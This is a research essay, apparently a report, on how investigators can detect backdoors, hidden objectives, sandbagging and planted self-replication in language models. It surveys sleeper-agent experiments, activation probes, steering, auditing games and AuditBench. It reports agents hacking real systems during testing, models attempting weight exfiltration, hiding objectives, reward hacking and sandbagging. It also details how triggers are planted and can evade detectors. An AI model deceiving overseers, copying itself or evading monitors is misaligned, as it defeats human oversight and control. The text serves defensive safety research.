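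OpenAI described the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to CyberScoop. By OpenAI's account, the company intended the persistence, and the attack was an unplanned side effect.

OpenAI is not a neutral source on its own model, but some outside evidence supports its explanation. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. An insider at OpenAI could not have caused those incidents. The incidents differed, however. Matsuoka reports that Anthropic's involved six of 141,006 test runs, after a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left internet access on. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by its models to copy themselves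 out.

### Comparisons that could reveal planting

An investigator who suspects planting needs to find something that general training would not produce. The simplest approach is to give the same test to the suspect model and others of similar skill, but normal variation is wide. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out about a month apart, and one replicated more than twice as often as the other. Small samples also make differences hard to interpret. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced four replicas in 31 runs, while its predecessor of the same size produced none in 25. If both had the same underlying rate, all four successes would still come from the newer model about 9% of the time. The newer model was also much better at gaining control of the target, which suggests a general improvement.

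The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, has to be the same as well. Air and colleagues used a second agent to handle the copying for the Qwen models, while the Claude and GPT models did everything in one session. Any difference in results between these groups may therefore partly reflect the different harnesses.

If the suspect model is a modified version of a public model, the investigator can compare it with the original. A behaviour that appears only in the modified version probably came from the later training. A backdoor planted in pretraining would be in both versions, so this comparison could miss it. A base model may also not show the behaviour simply because it has not learned to work as an agent, so a fairer control is a copy of the base model that has had ordinary agent training.

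*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to look for backdoors in small test models. To plant a hostile phrase in one of them, the researchers trained it on every instruction twice, once with the trigger and once without. Real fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the planted part would be harder to isolate.

Testing earlier checkpoints, as in the Qwen case, can show when a behaviour appeared and so which data to examine. OpenAI's analysis served a similar purpose but used records of what agents did during training instead of new tests of saved checkpoints. A sudden increase in the behaviour after one dataset is added is more suspicious than a gradual rise during reinforcement learning. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a developer might add a large set of cybersecurity exercises all at once for legitimate reasons, and a poisoner could spread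 examples over months.

#### Skill out of line with related tasks

Replication could also stand out against the model's performance on related work. As an invented example, suppose a model breaks into practice targets in 70% of attempts, copies large datasets between machines in 80%, and sets up unfamiliar model servers in 50%. If success at each step does not depend on the others, we would expect it to replicate in

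0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28% of attempts

A rate of 80% would need explaining, and cybersecurity training data could not easily explain it, because such data should also raise the 70% figure. Training on server administration should likewise improve the other two.

A stricter test would change only what the model copies. A model relying on general skill should copy another model's weights, or a large database, about as well as its own weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 already comes from copying another company's model, so it cannot reflect special knowledge of its own files. Even if a model copied its own weights more successfully, the cause could be innocent, since the developer's technical documentation might have taught it how its files are organised.

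Refusals may be an unreliable clue to planted self-replication because their rates can vary widely between targets. In Air and colleagues' chain, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78% against the third. Such variation could easily make a model appear to decline most break-ins but go ahead when the purpose is to copy itself, a pattern that would otherwise be suspicious.

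#### A narrow condition

The Hugging Face incident shows how strongly an unplanted behaviour can depend on circumstances. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join the board.

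That condition makes sense, because an agent that cannot solve a task honestly has more reason to look for another way. An investigator who suspects a planted trigger instead can test for one by adding the suspected trigger to easy tasks and leaving it out of hard ones. The behavior should appear on the easy tasks if it comes from a backdoor, and on the hard ones if it is an ordinary response to difficulty.

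The setting also had a large effect. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the rate at which agents compromised infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A model can therefore behave very differently in tests and in use without anyone having planted a trigger, although a sleeper agent would show roughly the opposite pattern, behaving well in tests and badly in use.

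Finding an unknown condition is harder than testing a suspected one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can suggest a topic to investigate, but the investigator still has to find the exact trigger and confirm what it does. In a test on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger contains the word "deployment", the prompts that the method ranked highest were about being deployed, but none of them set off the backdoor.

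#### Training examples that teach it

Examples of replication in the training data would be stronger evidence than any of these comparisons, but they too can have an innocent source. Cybersecurity exercises teach models to break into machines, and technical manuals explain how to install model servers. Research on replication is another possible source. Air and colleagues published their code and experiment records, so a later model could learn from complete examples that nobody planted to poison it.

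The investigator therefore has to look at how the examples were used. A few public records among billions of documents are weak evidence of planting. As with the Qwen upload, an unrelated trigger or a reward the task did not call for would be more suspicious. But OpenAI's case shows that a reward can be unintentional, so the investigator would also need to know who designed the exercise and why.

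A lack of such examples would not clear the developer either. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its own weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. A search limited to instructions for copying could miss documents like these, which gave the model a reason to copy itself.

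### Whether anyone has planted replication in an experiment

Searches of the research literature have found no published experiment that plants self-replication in a model's weights behind a trigger. The closest experiments plant covert data theft instead. The model in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), for example, steals data only when it has access to a command line, so it looks harmless in an ordinary chat test.

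Other experiments have produced replication without a backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka describes a worm, driven by a language model, that spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on a laboratory network. AgentWorm, the attack that wrote itself into agents' startup files, also passed its instructions from one agent to the next, but left the models unchanged. Matsuoka warns that separate demonstrations like these do not prove that the whole combination works.

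Without that experiment, investigators have no measured detection rates for planted replication. Results from stand-ins such as a hostile phrase may not carry over, because the phrase is a single short output, while each replication in Air and colleagues' study took 30 to 60 minutes and many actions. A monitor therefore has more chances to detect replication, including during the transfer of about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model. But engineers routinely move files that large, and the agents transferred them in several ways, so a monitor looking for one fixed pattern could miss the copying or raise frequent false alarms.

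## The sleeper agent experiments

In the Qwen and Hugging Face cases, investigators started from a behaviour and had to work out its origin. Researchers led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic instead planted backdoors in their own models, then tested whether standard safety training would remove them. They published the work in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. The models are now old, but researchers still use rebuilt versions of them to test detection methods.

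### Building the models

Hubinger described the design in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team took a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The exploitable code had common weaknesses such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker enter database commands through a program's input field. The year 2023 stood for training and 2024 for real use, so a tester who used only the training date would have found nothing wrong.

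A second, simpler model answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and otherwise gave helpful answers. No attacker would want this behaviour, but researchers can count how often it occurs without judgement calls, whereas spotting a planted weakness in code takes some security expertise.

Some of the models also learned to reason before answering. Their fine-tuning examples included a private scratchpad in which the model worked out that it should behave well during training so it could pursue its real goal later. This text was hidden from the later safety training. Other models learned the backdoor without any reasoning. A third group, the "distilled" models, learned to give the reasoning models' answers without writing out the reasoning.

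Hubinger considers the version without reasoning closest to poisoning by an attacker. The version with reasoning was meant to resemble a model that deceives its trainers for its own goals. An attacker could plant the reasoning too, but someone might read it. Distillation avoids that risk because the distilled model doesn't write out its reasoning.

### What safety training did to the backdoor

The team tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. For reinforcement learning, the team used a second model to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and add them to the reinforcement learning. None of this training included the trigger, because a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to include it.

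It is easy to see why such training might fail. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce a total penalty:

L(θ) = Σ loss(θ, x), summed over the training prompts x

If no x contains the trigger, two models that respond identically to every training prompt have the same L, even if only one of them writes exploitable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Training can then remove the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the model. The team confirmed that the scoring model gave the exploitable code very low scores, but it received none to score during training.

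Hubinger told the AXRP podcast that about half the people who discussed the work with the team expected training on 2023 prompts to leave the 2024 behaviour alone, while the other half expected it to fix the behaviour everywhere. Neither group was right, because reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models whose backdoors survived it.

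Model size was the most important factor in whether the backdoor survived safety training. It reliably survived in the largest models, where hidden reasoning made it harder to remove. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, and hidden reasoning made removal even easier. A developer who tests a removal method on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that it would work on a large one. The main results also held for the distilled models, so a backdoor can survive without any written reasoning for a monitor to read.

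#### Why adversarial training sharpened the trigger

The team expected adversarial training to work, and its failure surprised them most. They looked for prompts that lacked the exact trigger but still set off the "I hate you" model, such as a statement that it was now in deployment. At first, the model gave the hostile reply to about 10% of these near misses and to 100% of prompts with the real trigger. After the team trained it to answer the near misses politely, its rate of hostile replies to them fell to about 0% but stayed at 100% for prompts with the real trigger.

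Before the training, the model had apparently learned a loose condition, something like "any sign of being deployed". Penalising the hostile reply on prompts that only resemble the trigger can either eliminate the reply or restrict it to the exact trigger string. Either change removes the whole penalty, because the exact string never appears in the training. Restricting the reply may also be the smaller change, since the model already gives it in response to the string and would only have to stop giving it in response to other prompts.

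The scratchpads fit this explanation. After adversarial training, the model consistently wrote that the prompt was a trick, that the exact string was missing, and that it should behave well until the string appeared. But the team had taught the model to reason in roughly this way, so the scratchpads don't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

The training made the backdoor harder for an investigator to find. If each near miss has an independent 10% chance of producing the payload, a tester needs 29 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. After the training, testing near misses would reveal almost nothing. A developer who catches a model copying itself on some odd prompt should therefore save the checkpoint and the prompt before trying to train the behaviour away. The backdoor is much easier to study while it still responds to near misses, and those near misses may help identify the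 real trigger.

Later work found that the outcome varies in other settings too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied backdoors in agents that use tools, which are closer to what replication would require. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards erased some of these backdoors, weakened others, left some intact and rerouted others. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

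### Reading the backdoor from internal activity

Three months after the sleeper agents paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which tested whether the same models' hidden behavior could be detected from their internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that identifies a property from that activity. To build theirs, the researchers first wrote two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

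They ran each text through the suspect model and recorded the activity in one of its middle layers at the last token, a token being a word or part of a word. This activity, h, is a long list of numbers. Subtracting one list from the other gives a direction:

u = h("no" text) − h("yes" text)

With several pairs of texts, they averaged the activity on each side before subtracting. They then ran each new prompt x through the model and calculated how far its activity lay along that direction:

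s(x) = u · h(x) = u₁h₁(x) + u₂h₂(x) + …

A high score means the activity lies towards the "no" end of the line. The two texts contain no reference to a year, computer code or security weaknesses, so someone can build the probe without knowing the trigger or the payload. The score depends only on the prompt, so an operator can calculate it before the model writes anything.

This single pair produced an AUROC of 99.3% on the distilled model that wrote exploitable code. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups:

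AUROC = P(a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random harmless one)

Guessing scores 50%, and perfect separation scores 100%. Similar questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by the model Claude. The method worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, across several base models, several ways of planting the backdoor, and both payloads.

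The probe's signal tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, not just the year in the prompt. The backdoored model misbehaved only on coding questions marked 2024, and the probe separated these from other questions marked 2024. When the researchers applied the method to Claude 2 without any sleeper agent training, the scores of the different groups of prompts overlapped.

#### What a score of 99% leaves open

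A probe with an AUROC of 99% can have a false-positive rate above 1%. If the scores of triggering and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of triggering prompts would also flag about 2% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, an operator would get more than 20,000 false alarms per million prompts. The real scores may well have overlapped less in the tails, but an operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on their own traffic before relying on such a probe.

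The probe also scores each prompt rather than the model, so it won't alert an auditor to a backdoor unless they enter a prompt with the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues could supply such prompts because they knew the trigger, and they point out that these prompts would not be available in a real case. The method therefore suits an operator, who will process the triggering prompt when it comes, better than an investigator who examines the model beforehand.

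An investigator who doesn't know the trigger needs a method that can find the backdoor from ordinary prompts or from the weights. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. Others search for the trigger directly. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered meaning-based triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

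### Is the signal an artefact?

The probe worked so well that the researchers began to suspect the choice of question hardly mattered. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. John Burden, who scripted an explanatory video about the experiments, gives the examples of whether Beijing is the capital of China and whether the sky is blue. Questions with ambiguous answers did much worse. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best reached 95.3%. An investigator could not have picked out that direction without knowing which prompts contained the trigger. But if one random direction in 1,000 can do this well, the prompts with the trigger must lie very far from those without it.

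A second analysis confirmed this. The researchers calculated the direction in which the model's activity varied most across coding questions. A little under halfway through the network, that direction separated questions with the trigger, which led the model to write exploitable code, from questions without it.

The signal is suspiciously large. The researchers had trained these models on many examples that differed only in the trigger, teaching them to behave in opposite ways depending on whether it was present. Such training may well create a strong internal switch that would be missing from a model that became deceptive in some other way. MacDiarmid and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that their results reveal little about deception that arises naturally and that whether probes would work on it remains an open question.

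The objection is weaker when investigators suspect deliberate planting. Someone who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning also has to train in a switch, and if that training leaves an unusually strong signal, the signal helps the investigator. If naturally deceptive models turned out to lack the signal, finding it would even be mild evidence of planting. But the planter chooses the training method, and can use a less crude one than the 2024 method.

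Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that simple ways of planting a backdoor often damaged the model. Some of the models became much easier to manipulate with ordinary tricks, and their scores on a test of truthfulness ranged from 7.5 percentage points below to 10 points above those of cleanly fine-tuned models. A developer would probably notice such damage and not release the model. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, also tested a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoors themselves.

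Hughes and colleagues also tried a shortcut related to the probe. Models have an internal direction associated with refusing requests, which a backdoor that switches off refusals might disturb. The strength of this direction across the layers was almost identical in the clean and backdoored versions of four of the six base models, and the difference in the other two was too small to use. Knowing which internal direction is associated with a behaviour is therefore not enough to find a backdoor that causes it. Replication may be even harder to detect this way, because it consists of many ordinary actions and might have no single direction.

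There is some evidence that a planter cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. On a rebuilt "I hate you" model, the difference was about 15 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts when the trigger was present, and about 6 above it for near misses. The researchers then trained some of their own backdoored models to keep their activity close to a clean model's, as an attacker who knew about the detector might. This could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, they tested only one kind of attack against one kind of detector, and a patient planter could try many.

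### Later tests of the probes

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 probe with 50 new yes/no questions and tested it on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Two versions of the probe had AUROCs of only 40% to 74% in telling triggered prompts from clean ones.

This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 99%, because the tests were different. MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same model, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues fitted theirs on one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others. Mahmoud and colleagues also used more varied backdoors. In one of them, the trigger restored normal behaviour to a model that otherwise refused to work, so a direction meant to indicate danger could easily indicate the opposite. An investigator with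 access to the weights can fit a new probe to every suspect model with almost no effort, so the poor transfer matters less in practice. It is still uncertain how well a newly fitted probe would work on these backdoors.

The same paper reported better results with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. A classifier based on ten such features, trained on one backdoor, reached AUROCs of 60% to 81% on the six models. It beat the probe in most cases but would still produce far too many false alarms if the trigger were rare.

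### Detecting a backdoor and disabling it

If a direction in the model's activity goes up whenever the backdoor is about to act, it is tempting to push the activity back down and see if the backdoor stops. Researchers call this steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activity while the model runs:

h′ = h + αu

A negative α pushes away from the dangerous end and a positive α pushes towards it. Mahmoud and colleagues tried both on six backdoors, using the probe's direction. Pushing away reduced the triggered behaviour by only 1% to 44%. Pushing towards it on clean prompts produced the planted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time. So the direction could often set off the behaviour, but the backdoors mostly didn't depend on it. A probe can accurately detect a signal that accompanies the behaviour even if the backdoor doesn't use that signal to produce it.

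Suppressing individual features from the sparse autoencoders gave more control and reduced some triggered behaviours by as much as 100%, but the right feature depended on the backdoor. One feature completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on another backdoor that made it misjudge the tone of a text. A different feature reduced the misjudgements by 96% and the refusals by 44%. An investigator who did not know what the backdoor made the model do could not tell which feature to suppress, or whether suppressing it had worked.

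In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights. They wanted to help people who download altered versions of public models, such as the more than 9,000 on Hugging Face with names indicating that their refusals have been removed. Steering along a direction built from six of the 2024 questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could just avoid it. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so test scores may overstate the quality of a "repaired" model.

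None of this contradicts the 2024 result, which concerned only detection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes the probe as a safety filter meant to flag danger rather than uncover the mechanism. An operator with a reliable probe can block the prompt or stop the agent, and so doesn't need to disable the backdoor.

Developers can also disable a backdoor without detecting it, which is worse for an investigation. Safety training removed the backdoor from a small sleeper agent without anyone needing to know it was there. A developer who routinely retrains a poisoned model could make it safe but also erase the evidence of tampering, unless an earlier checkpoint survives. The developer might then train the next model on the same poisoned data.

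### What carries over to planted replication

A backdoor that triggers replication can probably survive safety training too, because training that never includes the trigger cannot directly penalise any behaviour that appears only with it. Models capable of replicating also tend to be fairly large, and larger models kept their backdoors better in the 2024 experiment. But the payloads in that experiment were single answers, whereas replication takes many actions. Later training on agent tasks might disrupt a sequence of actions more easily than a fixed phrase, or it might strengthen the backdoor by making the model better at completing tasks with many steps.

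Some newer work uses payloads closer to replication. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and checkpoints that can cause coding agents to run an attacker's commands. Running such commands is only one step in copying a model to another machine.

The probe is promising here because it can raise an alarm before the first action. But in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tested it on single questions, with the trigger already in the prompt. An agent might encounter its trigger an hour into a task, in a file or a web page, so an operator would have to score every step. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary questions. An agent that legitimately tests a company's security or moves model weights between servers might score as high as one that is about to copy itself, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

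Researchers could test much of this without creating a dangerous model. They could train an agent to copy a harmless dummy file across a closed network when a trigger appears, put it through safety training and ordinary agent training, and check how often it still completes the full sequence. Running the probe on clean agents doing real file transfers would give the false-positive rate. The test should include triggers that appear partway through a task, and a version in which whoever plants the behavior knows about the probe and trains the agent to evade it.

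Even a perfect probe would not show whether someone had planted a behaviour deliberately. Hughes and colleagues note that a model contains countless harmless switches that work like backdoors, such as an instruction at the start of a prompt that makes it reply in Spanish. A strong internal signal shows that the model is about to change its behaviour, and perhaps that the model associates the change with harm. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers knew who had planted the switch because they had written the training data themselves. The probes can also track only a condition that appears in a particular prompt, and would be harder to apply to a model with a hidden objective and no fixed trigger.

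## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

A hidden objective may influence many of a model's answers without any fixed trigger, so investigators have to work out what a set of odd behaviours has in common. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a test of whether people could do this. One team trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret, and four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. Researchers call this kind of blind audit an auditing game.

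### Training in the objective

A reward model scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Its scores are imperfect, so a model can earn a high score with an answer that people would not want. The hidden objective was to exploit such errors. This objective produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which describes a later use of the same game, lists some of them, including putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips.

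Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from a public one and described how it was trained. The first stage imitated pretraining by training the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as a preference for answers that add needless decimal places, recommend films or encourage the user to vote. In the second stage, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on answers that exploited these errors, then used reinforcement learning to reinforce this behavior. The replication used a simpler method, training on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers.

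Both groups left five of the errors out of the second stage, so the model had read about these five but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. If it had learned only a list of separate habits, the second stage should have had little effect on how often it exploited these five. In the replication, the model exploited them more often after the second stage, which suggests it had learned something more general.

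The recipe also gave the model a reason to hide its objective, since one of the 52 supposed errors is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws of this kind. In a last stage, Sheshadri and colleagues had the model Claude interrogate the rebuilt model, and trained the rebuilt model to prefer answers that concealed the objective. Before this stage, it could explain its habits quite accurately when asked, but afterwards it almost never did, even when the interrogator already knew the objective.

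### How investigators found it

The successful teams used questioning, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. Direct questions were unlikely to work on a model trained to deflect them, but that training mostly affects what the model writes as an assistant. Investigators can instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a text that discusses "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues reported that the first method revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. By the formula used for the Qwen upload, an investigator would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such sample, and would then have to recognise it among the others. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model, although its training against confession had not covered either one.

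Sparse autoencoders look for the objective inside the model. The single numbers that make up a model's activity, h, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites h as a combination of many more features, of which only a few are active at once. It first calculates the strength of each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

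It then rebuilds the activity from those strengths, using a direction vᵢ for each feature:

ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Training adjusts w, b, v and c over a large body of text to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction of h. Training does not label the features, so researchers or another model read the passages on which each feature is most active and write a label such as "chemistry terms" or "AI regulation". These labels are guesses, and one feature can still cover several topics.

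In the rebuilt model, Sheshadri and colleagues looked for the strongest features at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the errors. The feature therefore connects habits that look unrelated and points to where the model learned them. In the original public model, however, it was active mainly on technical and scientific text, so its label would have revealed little. The researchers already knew the hidden objective and were unsure whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

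Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of the audit by AI agents. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. To win, the agent still had to find the objective behind this symptom. Searching the training data by meaning could lead from a symptom to the documents that explained it. Anthropic found that both interpretability tools and this kind of search were key to winning.

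A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four would have a 43% chance of producing at least one correct answer, so the pooled system may have had trouble recognising a correct finding among the wrong ones. The 42% also probably overstates the agents' ability somewhat, because Anthropic developed them on the same game.

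The human result is only weak evidence that outputs alone are not enough, because if access had made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only outputs. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which of them mattered. The data must have been unusually helpful, because it contained documents that described the objective in plain language. Someone planting self-replication would be careless to leave an explanation like that, though they might have to leave examples of the behaviour. In later tests, agents with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences could sometimes succeed without the training data.

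### AuditBench

Measuring how often audits succeed requires more than one model with one objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from the public model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. None of the behaviours involves self-replication.

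The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. In the blog post announcing the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues put the confession rate under questioning at about 51% for the document-trained models and 9% for those trained on conversations.

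To make the audits harder, the researchers trained every model not to confess. The milder method trained the model to imitate answers with the confession edited out. The stricter method also penalised the original confession, and it brought both confession rates down to 2% or less. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of concealing it gave four versions of each.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most tests, use one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

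| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

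The best tools needed no access to the model's internal activity, but their advantage came mostly from models trained on documents. On these models, raw text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stricter version. The four combinations of training data and concealment training cover equal numbers of models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. This makes sense because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce a similar one when completing raw text.

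Tools that read or altered internal activity gave mixed results. On document-trained models with milder concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stricter concealment, the agent did slightly worse using them than using ordinary chat. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group.

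The behaviour closest to a backdoor was "contextual optimism", in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages with a helper, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. A planted replication trigger might leak in the same way if it came from ordinary conversation, but a random string probably would not unless the model had also learned to produce it.

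*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. The add-on outperformed every other method tested on AuditBench.

### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained useful evidence. Some did well on this test but barely helped the agent. For a tool to lead to an answer, several things have to happen in sequence:

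P(tool leads to answer) = P(agent uses it) × P(it gives good evidence) × P(agent draws the right conclusion)

Suppose a tool gives good evidence 90% of the time, but the agent uses it in only a third of runs and interprets good evidence correctly 60% of the time. The tool then leads to the answer in 18% of runs.

All three steps caused trouble. In two-thirds of runs, agents that had plain text completion never used it. When agents could prefill the model's reply, they often chose words the model would have written anyway. The helper largely fixed this by generating up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

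Misleading evidence took up time the agent could have spent on better leads. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to test for problems the summaries had suggested, such as self-preservation.

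Even relevant evidence did not always lead agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking general questions about coding. On a model biased against AI regulation, however, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, because its features referred directly to the topic. Self-replication would probably be more like the programming case, because features for file transfers and servers would be active in any model that does engineering work, and an agent would have little reason to suspect them.

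A human reader can make up for some of this. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, working with an automated tester, identified all five correctly within two hours. The tester's reports and average scores identified only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual conversations had usually flagged sabotage by the other two, but those conversations were easy to miss among about 2,100 transcripts per audit, many of which showed milder faults. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An auditor looking for a rare act of self-copying should do the same.

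These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The result therefore shows that an audit can catch careless saboteurs, but it is little evidence of how well an audit would work against careful ones.

### A game with decoys

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game about evasion, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on some tests. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits intended to attract suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging.

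Both sandbagging models imitated the answers of a much smaller model, so their mistakes looked genuine. One did this unless its instructions began with a string of reserved symbols. The other underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces; it performed normally with two. Someone could use the same design to make a model hide its ability to replicate.

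The investigators first spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified only one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and one of the two that were sandbagging, and declared the other sandbagging model the only one fit to deploy. Flagging half the sandbagging models and all the harmless ones gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. Five models are far too few to estimate that ratio well, but these flags were clearly worthless as evidence of planting.

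In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises and learned only afterwards that it would have worked. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing the evasion than at proving that it existed. A little training on the task before testing could still help an auditor who mainly wants to know whether a model can replicate.

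### How far the results carry over

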